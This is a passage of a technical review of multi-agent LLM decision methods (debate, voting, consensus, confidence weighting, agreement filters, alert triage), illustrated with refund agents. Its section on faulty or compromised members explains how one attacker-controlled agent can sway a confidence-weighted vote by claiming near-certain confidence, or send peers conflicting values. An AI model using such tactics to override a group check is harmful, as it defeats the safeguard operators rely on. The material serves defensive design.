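Compared with having each voter reconsider alone, having voters read one another's reasoning corrected 107 majority verdicts, made another 107 wrong, and used 57% more tokens. Hao and colleagues note that *Debate or Vote* also attributed much of the apparent benefit of debate to the first majority vote.

These results come from copies of one older model and a single round of discussion. Models also differ widely in how often they change their answers. In the control condition, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. An operator should therefore run the same control on the refund agents before attributing any improvement to debate.

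### Closing with a vote or a consensus

Agents can end a discussion with a vote or continue until enough of them agree. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024), a thesis posted online in July 2026, compared these rules using Llama 3 models. Under consensus, agents took turns accepting or revising the latest solution until half, two thirds or all of them agreed. Under voting, they discussed the problem for three rounds, wrote final solutions and voted on them.

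The table shows results averaged over three voting rules and three consensus rules. Figures are accuracy in percent, except for SQuAD 2.0, which uses F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer.

| Task | 8B model, voting | 8B model, consensus | 70B model, voting | 70B model, consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 51.7 | 54.0 | 73.8 | 72.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 31.1 | 36.0 | 54.6 | 57.2 |
| GPQA | 29.7 | 31.0 | 44.6 | 45.2 |
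| SQuAD 2.0 (answers from a passage) | 56.7 | 43.6 | 69.9 | 56.4 |
| StrategyQA | 58.6 | 58.4 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 54.8 | 28.4 | 59.6 | 60.9 |
| Hard math | 8.4 | 9.7 | 12.0 | 23.2 |

Kaesberg concludes that consensus suits knowledge tasks and voting suits logic tasks. The smaller model's results roughly fit this, but the large gap between the two methods on MuSR arose partly because the model failed to follow the instructions under consensus. With the larger model, however, voting was slightly ahead on MMLU, a knowledge test, and consensus was well ahead on math.

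The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the closing rule from that of the discussion's length. On MMLU, the smaller model's agents reached a majority consensus in the first round 80% of the time, while voters always had to talk for three rounds. In a separate test on StrategyQA, accuracy tended to fall as agents talked for more rounds before voting, although the results were noisy. Some of the losses under voting may therefore come from the extra discussion.

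*L-MAD* (2026) found that in legal reasoning, consensus generally worked better for models with 30 billion parameters or more, while voting worked better for 8-billion-parameter models, which often accepted the first or dominant argument uncritically. Model size made no such difference in Kaesberg's tests, where consensus was ahead on four of the seven tasks at both sizes. Neither rule is reliably better, so an operator has to compare them on past refunds.

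On SQuAD 2.0, voting did better when the passage contained the answer, but consensus was better at recognizing when the answer was missing. So a refund team that often pays when the customer's message doesn't justify any refund might benefit from a consensus rule.

The voting rule can also fail. When agents could approve as many solutions as they liked, they approved so many that 59% of the MMLU discussions with the smaller model reached the fifth and last round without a decision. Giving each agent a single vote settled more than 99% of these discussions at the first attempt.

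### Token confidence depends on the role

Token probabilities may give an operator little help in deciding which agent in a debate to believe. When Hao and colleagues recorded the probability of the token that gave each agent's answer, it averaged 91.7% for right first answers and 87.1% for wrong ones, a gap of only about a quarter of a standard deviation. GPT-4o wrote this token after its reasoning, so the probability has the saturation problem described earlier.

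The probability was also little help in predicting which right answers agents would abandon. Four features describing how the peers had voted predicted this with an AUROC of 0.789, while four other features, including the agent's confidence, reached 0.479, no better than chance.

Confidence over a whole argument can be more informative, but how much depends on the agent's job. *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent that proposes a reading of a student essay with one that audits it. Token confidence flagged critical reasoning failures, such as invented evidence, with an AUROC of 0.804 for the proposer and 0.634 for the auditor. Its average correlation with reasoning quality was 0.335 for the proposer and 0.177 for the auditor.

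These AUROC figures are averages of the best results from the two essay sets in the early-token study described earlier, so they don't independently confirm that study. The researchers have not yet reported results for math or factual questions.

One threshold is unlikely to suit both the proposer and the auditor. In the middle of the arguments, the auditor's token probabilities were about 0.05 lower than the proposer's, perhaps because there are many more ways to criticize a decision than to support it. A shared threshold would therefore flag more of the auditor's sound arguments than the proposer's. Separate thresholds fix that problem but can't make the auditor's score better at distinguishing failures from sound arguments. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, thresholds that wrongly flagged 20% of sound arguments in each role would catch about 64% of the proposer's failures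 and 36% of the auditor's.

In a weighted vote, an agent that objects to a refund may write less predictable text than one that supports it, and would then lose influence just because it objected. The operator should fit a separate correction for each role, or have both agents give a one-word verdict and score only that word.

### Passing uncertainty between agents

Agents in a debate usually see one another's text but not the probabilities behind it. In *DebUnc*, Yoffe, Amayuelas and Wang (2024) tried to supply this information in three-round debates between three copies of Mistral-7B. They measured each agent's uncertainty as the average entropy of its tokens and passed it to the other agents in two ways.

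The first method was to write a confidence from 1 to 10 next to each answer. The software took the inverse of each agent's uncertainty and scaled the results to average 5. If all three agents had the same uncertainty, each received a 5, whether that uncertainty was high or low.

The second method changed the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. It divided the weights on each agent's answer by that agent's uncertainty, then rescaled them to keep the same total. If two answers each receive 0.30 of the attention and their uncertainties are 0.5 and 1.0, the division gives 0.60 and 0.30, and rescaling gives 0.40 and 0.20.

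| Source of the uncertainty | Written in the prompt | Applied to attention |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 53.8% | 55.1% |
| A perfect signal that knows which answers are right | 56.8% | 66.8% |

A standard debate was right 53.2% of the time on the same five benchmarks, so token entropy added at most two percentage points. Token entropy's AUROC was only 0.627, which partly explains the small gain. But even perfect information added only 3.6 points when the agents had to read it as a number. Kaesberg likewise found that changing what voters could see, including confidence scores, made little difference. If an operator has a good score, it is better for the software to use it when counting the votes than to show it to the agents. An operator can change the attention weights only in a model it hosts.

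### A faulty or compromised member

An agent may also be broken or under an attacker's control. Engineers call a member of a group Byzantine if it can behave in any way, including sending different messages to different members. The name comes from a problem that Leslie Lamport and colleagues posed, in which generals must agree on a plan even though some are traitors.

The classical result is that a group of n members can tolerate f Byzantine ones only if:

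f < n/3

A group of seven agents can tolerate two that lie, but a group of three can't tolerate even one. Suppose the first of three agents tells the second that the refund is $48 and tells the third that it is $84. When the second and third compare what they heard, the third can't tell which of the other two is lying.

This limit applies to agents that have to agree by exchanging messages. If each agent instead sends one ballot directly to the operator's application, a faulty agent can't tell different agents different things. The honest agents then only need to outnumber the faulty ones, provided that the honest agents agree on the right answer.

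A faulty member can also block a decision. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) tested groups with a controlled share of Byzantine agents and found that the groups failed mostly by not reaching agreement, rather than by agreeing on a bad value. A refund system therefore needs a time limit, after which the case goes to a person.

When votes are weighted by confidence, a single faulty agent can override the majority if its confidence is high enough. Suppose four honest agents reject an $84 refund with a confidence of 0.80 each, and a faulty one approves it with 0.997. A plain vote rejects the refund by four to one. With log-odds weights, the rejections total 5.55 and the approval counts for 5.81, so the refund goes through.

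### CP-WBFT

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes CP-WBFT, a confidence-weighted scheme for groups with faulty members. First, each agent adopts the answer of any connected agent that is more confident than itself. The system then chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence and counts supporters only to break ties.

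The confidence is either a number the agent reports or the output of a probe on the model's internal states. Neither uses token probabilities.

The researchers tested groups of seven agents and labelled six in each group Byzantine (faulty). When the agents used the probe and were all connected to one another, the share with the right answer rose from 14.3% (one in seven) to 100% on both school math and a test of safe responses. When a faulty agent was at the center of a star-shaped network, the share reached only 28.6%, although the system still chose the right answer every time.

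Stated confidence worked less well. In the fully connected network, it raised the share of agents that were right from 70% to 90% on math but only from 25.7% to 30% on safety. In a tree-shaped network, the share on safety fell from 20% to 8.6%.

Six faulty agents out of seven is far beyond the classical limit, but the experiment tested a different kind of fault. The "Byzantine" agents were weaker models, such as GPT-3.5-turbo alongside the stronger GPT-4o-mini, and they answered as well as they could. In the math test with stated confidence, starting accuracy was 70%, so on average at least 3.9 of the six started with the right answer. Each task also had only ten questions, which Zheng and colleagues picked because strong models tended to get them right and weak models wrong.

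*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) objects that CP-WBFT assumes faulty agents report their confidence honestly. If agents state their own confidence, a single agent that always claims 1.00 would beat six honest agents at 0.99, because the rule compares the average confidence behind each answer. CP-WBFT may help a team find its most capable member, but the experiment provides no evidence that it can withstand an attacker.

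### When a majority is safe

Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, proves a condition under which a majority verdict can't be changed by small changes to the input. With an odd number of voters, more than half of them must meet two requirements:

- Each gives the same verdict on every slightly altered version of the input.
- They all give the same verdict as one another.

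The other voters then cannot change the result. The second requirement is necessary because if three of five voters are steady but two of them approve and one rejects, the remaining two can still decide the result. The theorem covers only the small changes specified in advance, and a steady majority can still be wrong.

It also assumes a plain vote. In a weighted vote, the steady voters need more than half of the total weight, and text in the input can distort a voter's confidence even if its verdict stays the same. A cap on each weight, together with a minimum, restores the guarantee. If every weight lies between w and W, and all n − f reliable voters agree, the other f can't overturn them as long as:

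W/w < (n − f)/f

With five voters, one of them unreliable, the largest weight must be less than four times the smallest. If the operator counts any confidence below 0.70 as 0.70, capping confidence at 0.96 keeps log-odds weights within this limit. Tolerating two unreliable voters lowers the limit to 1.5 times and the cap to about 0.78, which makes the weighting close to a plain vote. Tolerating more unreliable voters therefore means making less use of the confidence scores.

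### Keeping votes and scores independent

The operator can collect and store every agent's vote before any discussion. A unanimous first vote can go straight to the gate, and only split votes need a second round. If the majority changes from $48 in the first round to $84 in the second, the operator has a reason to send the case to a person. Kaesberg also found that having every agent write its own first draft, instead of revising the first agent's, improved the average score on StrategyQA under almost every closing rule.

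The confidence score that weights an agent's vote should come from outside that agent. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, the agents that receive an answer compute its confidence, so a faulty sender can't simply claim a high score. The paper also builds on a family of algorithms in which each agent discards the most extreme values it receives and averages the rest.

For refunds, the operator could run the second-model scorer described earlier on each proposed call and ignore any confidence the agents state. The scorer should not see the agents' reasoning. The cap is still needed because every vote's weight would depend on this one scorer, which could be wrong.

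## A voting team compared with a single-model check

A team of agents costs several times as much as one agent, so it should outperform the other ways the operator could spend that money. In a fair comparison, the team and the single model decide the same cases with the same total compute, and the single model is the best one available, not the average member of the team. If either side can pass cases to a person, the comparison includes coverage as well as accuracy.

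The more accurate check can cost more overall. Suppose that, out of 100 refunds, a voting team accepts 40 and gets one wrong, while a single-model check accepts 80 and gets three wrong. Each sends the rest to a person for review. The team is more accurate on the refunds it accepts, at 97.5% against 96.3%. If a wrong refund costs $200 and a review costs $5, the team also costs less, at $500 against $700 before the cost of compute. But if a wrong refund costs $50, the single-model check costs less, at $250 against $350, because it sends 40 fewer refunds to a person.

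### Equal compute

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) lists six things that "the same compute" can mean: reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, delay, independent samples and calls to outside tools. Since no comparison can equalize all six, researchers should choose which to match before they see the results. A team's gain over a baseline then counts only if the baseline used at least as much of each matched resource. If a baseline does just as well using no more of those resources, the team has shown no gain.

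The same paper works out how many independent samples cost as many tokens as a debate:

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

K is the number of agents, T is the number of rounds, counting the first answers as a round, and r is the share of a sample's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. If three agents answer and then debate for one round (K = 3, T = 2), and r is 0.2, then k is 6 + 6 × 0.2 = 7.2, so a fair comparison for this team is a vote of about seven samples.

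Many studies compare a team with a single answer. In *Debate or Vote*, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average, and a debate between five agents raised this by 4.5 points to 71.5%. A plain vote over the agents' first answers, before any debate, did better than the debate, at 74.7%.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi checked the tables of nine studies for this problem. Five of them reported both a single answer and a vote over samples. Teams beat the single answer in 123 comparisons, but 53 of those wins disappeared when the team was compared with the vote instead. Most of those 53 wins over the single answer were small enough to be chance. Six of the nine studies set out to question the value of teams, so these counts don't show how often teams fail in general.

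A controlled test in the same paper used five copies of Llama 3.1 8B on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro. Three rounds of debate reached 56.7% accuracy using about 19,600 tokens per question, while a vote over 16 samples reached 58.1% using about 14,000. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance. For anyone who treats agreement as a sign of safety, the more important result is that all five agents agreed on a wrong answer on 16.4% of questions after debate, compared with 2.4% for five agents that answered separately.

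Teams of agents that divide the work don't clearly do better than a single agent. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of a planner, an executor and a critic, all based on the same 7-billion-parameter model. On 134 household tasks from ALFWorld, the team completed 76.9% and the single agent 75.4%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The two used equal compute only while the researchers were improving the prompts. In the final test, the team made 1.8 times as many model calls per task and still had no clear advantage.

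A paper's title can also overstate the case against teams. *PACE* includes the data from *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), which gave single agents and teams the same number of reasoning tokens. Teams trailed by an average of 0.7 points. However, one of the team arrangements was really a single agent refining its own answer, and without it teams led by 0.2 points, which is effectively a tie.

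### The best model against the majority

Whether voting appears to improve accuracy can depend on the baseline. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of them. The models' published scores average 74.6%, so the vote beat the average model by almost ten points. But the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. The vote was about six points less accurate than that model and needed 15 times as many calls.

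The models' errors were highly correlated. On questions that some models got wrong, those models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The vote also gave the weakest model, which got 57.7% of the questions right, the same weight as the strongest.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but with four options, 15 random guessers would include a right guess on 98.7% (1 − 0.75¹⁵). The 98.4% therefore doesn't show that the models collectively know the answers, although Manrique and colleagues interpret it that way. They also conclude that no rule for combining the models without labels could recover that knowledge, but they tested only a plain majority vote. Weighting the models or leaving out the weak ones might have come closer to the best score.

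Choosing the best model on the same questions used to measure its accuracy gives that model a slight advantage. Gemini's lead over every other model was statistically significant, so this probably matters little here. An operator comparing models of similar strength should choose the baseline on one set of past decisions and run the comparison on another.

### Choosing when every model disagrees

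A mixed team needs a rule for cases without a majority. Agrawal, Aralikatti and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Answer Selection for Improved Reasoning in Multi-LLM Systems*, use token probabilities. Each of N models writes an answer, and then every model scores every answer by teacher forcing. The software averages the scores:

Score(Y) = (1/N) Σ_i (1/T) Σ_t ln P_i(y_t | question, earlier tokens)

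P_i is the probability that model i gives to a token, and T is the number of tokens in answer Y. Suppose three models propose three different refunds:

| Proposed refund | Score from model A | Score from model B | Score from model C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $84, from model A | −0.3 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| $48, from model B | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| $36, from model C | −1.5 | −1.4 | −0.4 | −1.1 |

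Each model gives its own proposal the highest score, but $48 has the best average. The researchers call the average score calibrated because the same models score every answer. Nobody has fitted it to outcomes, so it isn't calibrated in the usual sense, and the operator can't use it to set a threshold for payment. Scoring with three models takes nine passes, and the operator needs the same access to each model as for teacher forcing with a single scorer.

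Agrawal and colleagues report gains of about 3 to 5 points on three benchmarks over a team vote that breaks ties at random. They also make a fairer comparison, giving the best of the three models, Qwen2.5-7B, as many calls as the whole team.

| Test | Best model alone | Three models, random tie-breaks | Three models, likelihood score | Three models, debate and score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School math, 9 calls | 82.6% | 76.2% | 77.2% | 84.9% |
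| Science questions, 3 calls | 86.0% | 83.9% | 89.0% | – |

The mixed team beat the best model by three points on the science questions but lost to it by more than five on math unless the models also debated. Debate increases the number of input tokens per call.

Some of the figures are inconsistent. When each model wrote one answer to the math questions, the score raised accuracy from 47.9% to 70.0%, the study's upper limit for choosing among those answers. A variant reached 71.0%, above that limit. On MMLU, the summary gives a gain of 3.4 points without debate, but the gains in the six subjects average 2.0 points. The method is a sensible way to break ties, but its benefit is uncertain.

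### Agreement as a filter

Repeated runs are much better at showing which answers to trust than at finding a better answer. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four agents ten times each on 200 HotpotQA questions. The agents could search for and read documents. The last two columns show the results when the system answers only if three runs agree.

| Agent's model | One run | Majority of three | Accuracy when all three agree | Coverage |
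|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Majority voting added at most 2 points. Requiring all three runs to agree added 6 to 14 points for three of the models, but only about 1 for Gemini.

A simple example shows why the two uses differ. Suppose an agent always gets 60 of 100 refunds right and always gets 10 wrong. On the other 30, each run is equally likely to propose the right amount or one particular wrong amount. A single run and a majority vote of three runs both get 75 right on average, because voting doesn't improve the odds on the uncertain 30. But all three runs agree on only a quarter of those 30 on average, so a filter that requires unanimity removes most of them. It accepts 77.5 refunds on average, of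 which 63.75, or 82%, are right. Most of the remaining errors are the ten refunds that the agent always gets wrong.

Voting chooses the right answer only if that answer is the most common one, but it can work as a filter as long as the runs disagree more often when the agent is likely to be wrong.

Mehta counts a question as consistently wrong if the majority answer was wrong and the ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions. Such questions made up 5.5% to 10% of the total, depending on the model, and Mehta treats them as the limit on what filtering can achieve. These questions don't explain Gemini's result, since they made up 9% of its total and 10% of Claude's. Gemini may have reached the same wrong answers through more than two sequences of actions, which would exclude those questions from the count.

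The gains of 6 to 14 points also come from comparing accuracy on the accepted questions with accuracy on all of them. A fairer comparison would be with a single run that uses a confidence score to accept the same share of questions. Mehta compared agreement with stated confidence on half of the questions. Agreement predicted failures better in all three models tested, with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.74 against 0.48 to 0.55, but the study didn't test token probabilities. In the tool-call tests by Zhao and colleagues, a second model's score did better than agreement for agents that rarely varied their calls, but not for those that varied them more.

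Running a refund agent to completion three times could also pay the customer three times. For actions with side effects, each run has to stop before executing its proposed call, and only one of the matching calls should be executed.

Requiring different models to agree is an older version of the same idea. *Probabilistic Consensus through Ensemble Validation* (Naik, 2024) tested it on 78 questions and answers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote in the style of India's civil service exam. Experts judged 57 of them, or 73.1%, to be correct. A panel of two or three models then answered each question, and the system approved it only if they all gave the same answer. Of the approved questions, 93.9% were correct with two models and 95.6% with three.

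Naik's scores imply that two models approved 46 correct questions and 3 wrong ones, while three models approved 43 correct and 2 wrong. Adding the third model removed one more wrong question, but also three correct ones. With so few cases, the 95% confidence intervals for the share of approved questions that were correct are wide, running from 83.5% to 97.9% for two models and from 85.2% to 98.8% for three. One of the validators had also written the questions. The study is an early demonstration that agreement between models can filter out errors, but it is too small to support a particular error rate.

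### Auditing the point of disagreement

Instead of discarding split votes, a system can examine where the agents' reasoning parted. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, do this with a method called AgentAuditor:

1. The software splits each agent's reasoning into short steps.
2. It merges steps with similar meanings, which produces a tree with a branch wherever the agents diverge.
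3. At each branch, an auditor model reads the shared steps and the next few steps on either side, and chooses the better-supported branch.
4. The chosen path leads to the final answer.

For the refund, all the agents might agree that the order cost $84 and that one item broke. One branch would then assume the customer wants to return everything, while the other would refund only the broken item. The auditor could settle the case by checking that assumption against the customer's message.

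Yang and colleagues tested AgentAuditor on four kinds of team built from small models. Its average accuracy across four benchmarks was 2.7 to 3.6 points higher than a majority vote's. The clearest gain came on school math questions where the majority was wrong and a minority was right. AgentAuditor chose the right answer on 65% of these, compared with 7% for an ordinary judge model. It also used about 970 tokens to decide each question, compared with the judge's 1,760 or so, because it didn't read every agent's complete reasoning. The researchers had trained the auditor not to follow popular but wrong branches, so the results don't show how much the tree contributed by itself.

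The auditor can also overrule a majority that is right, and it did so on 2.7% of the math questions where the majority was right. If the majority is right on 95% of cases, this lowers accuracy by about 2.6 points. To make up that loss at a recovery rate of 65%, a minority would have to hold the right answer on at least 4% of all cases, when the majority is wrong on only 5%. Auditing therefore helps little when a team is already very accurate. Qwen-7B teams reached 92% to 94% on school math by voting, and auditing added only 0.4 to 0.7 points. Auditing also can't help when every agent makes the same mistake.

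### Confidence-weighted votes on tool calls

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tested confidence-weighted voting on tool calls. The closest is *Beyond Confidence* (2026), which studies agents that search for information over many steps. It weights votes for the final answers of complete runs by token probabilities or stated confidence, and compares these weights with ones based on the documents the agents retrieved.

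The paper points out that a misleading document can give an agent both a wrong answer and high confidence in it, because the agent computes both kinds of confidence after reading what it has retrieved. Tool calls would have the same problem, since a wrong price in an order record, as in the earlier example, would mislead every voter that reads it. In the tests on questions described earlier, weighted votes mainly reduced the number of samples needed, and it is unknown whether they would do even that for tool calls.

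### Security alert triage

Security teams face a similar decision thousands of times a day. When detection software raises an alert, someone has to search the logs and either close the alert or escalate it to a specialist. Closing an alert about a real attack is the more serious mistake, because nobody may look at it again.

In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1 agents on 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from an attack.

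| Method | Attacks caught | Alerts sent to analysts | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| One short investigation | 59.6% | about 11% | 5,075 |
| Majority of three longer investigations | 45.8% | 8.5% | 28,002 |
| AIDA, a team with separate roles | 96.9% | 18.4% | 33,942 |

The majority vote across three investigations used more than five times as many tokens as the short investigation and missed 31 more attacks. Voting may not be the only cause, because the three investigations also followed a different procedure from the short one. Longer searches more often returned no results, and the agents tended to treat an empty result as a sign that the alert was harmless.

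Majority voting is also a poor rule when missing an attack is far worse than reviewing an extra alert. The study tested five single-agent methods, including the vote. Escalating an alert whenever at least one of them did would have caught 199 of the 225 attacks, or 88%. It would also have escalated 143 harmless alerts, so analysts would have had to review 27% of all alerts.

AIDA uses a team of agents that don't vote. One agent gathers evidence and commits to a decision, another challenges it without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a judge decides or asks for more evidence. The judge requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. On a subset of 300 alerts, the full team had an F1 of 0.952, a score that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of escalated alerts that were attacks. The first agent alone scored 0.917 using less than a fifth of the tokens,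 and the difference in F1 could be due to chance. Much of AIDA's advantage over the earlier methods may therefore come from how this agent gathers evidence and from its instructions, which the researchers had refined on 170 other alerts.

In *CORTEX*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025) report a clearer advantage for a team, on alerts from company security centers. Their system assigns different types of alert to specialized agents. It had an F1 of 0.78 on alerts that needed action, compared with 0.66 for a single agent with the same tools, but it used 5.7 times as many tokens and took 152 seconds per alert instead of 45. The researchers matched the limits on tool use but not the number of tokens, so they did not test a single agent that used as many tokens by repeating its investigations.

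Neither system uses token probabilities. AIDA's agents state their confidence as numbers from 0 to 1. The judge sees these numbers but has instructions to weigh the evidence instead of applying a threshold. The challenger's number was at least 0.8 on all 31 alerts where the judge reversed the proposed decision and at most 0.2 on all the others. The judge had read the number and may have followed it, so this split doesn't establish that the number is a good signal. CORTEX doesn't use its models' confidence. It applies thresholds to risk scores from the security software and escalates an alert if any of its specialized checks calls for it.

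### Which check to use

Under the cost rule described earlier, accepting decisions without review saves money only if a mistake costs less than 1/(1 − p) times as much as a review, where p is the share of those decisions that are right. Three agreeing runs were right about 88% of the time in Mehta's tests, so skipping a $5 review saves money only if a mistake costs less than about $42. At the 95.6% that Naik measured, the limit is about $114. Neither accuracy is high enough to skip reviewing refunds where a mistake costs $200.

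The table gives these limits as multiples of the cost of a review. They come from tasks of different difficulty, so they can't be used to rank the checks, and an operator should replace them with figures from labelled decisions. The faster checks can run on every decision, and the slower ones only on decisions the faster ones can't settle.

| Check | Cost of a mistake | Added delay | Kind of action |
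|---|---|---|---|
| One score from the agent's own token probabilities | A few times the cost of a review | Almost none | Frequent actions that are easy to undo, such as searches, labels and drafts |
| A second model's score | About 2 to 8 times, from Zhao and colleagues' results on ordinary errors | Under 0.2 seconds in their test | Single tool calls whose arguments the model can check against the request, such as small refunds |
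| Repeated runs that must all agree | About 8 times, from Mehta's results for three of four models | One full run if they run in parallel, at three times the compute | Research and analysis by an agent whose answers vary, with no side effects before the final step |
| A mixed team that must agree | About 20 times, from Naik's small test | The slowest member's run, or minutes if the agents also gather evidence | Judgments for which several models of similar strength are available, with split votes going to a person |
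| A person | Anything higher, or any mistake that nobody can undo | Minutes to hours | Large payments, deletions, messages to outsiders and actions too rare to test |
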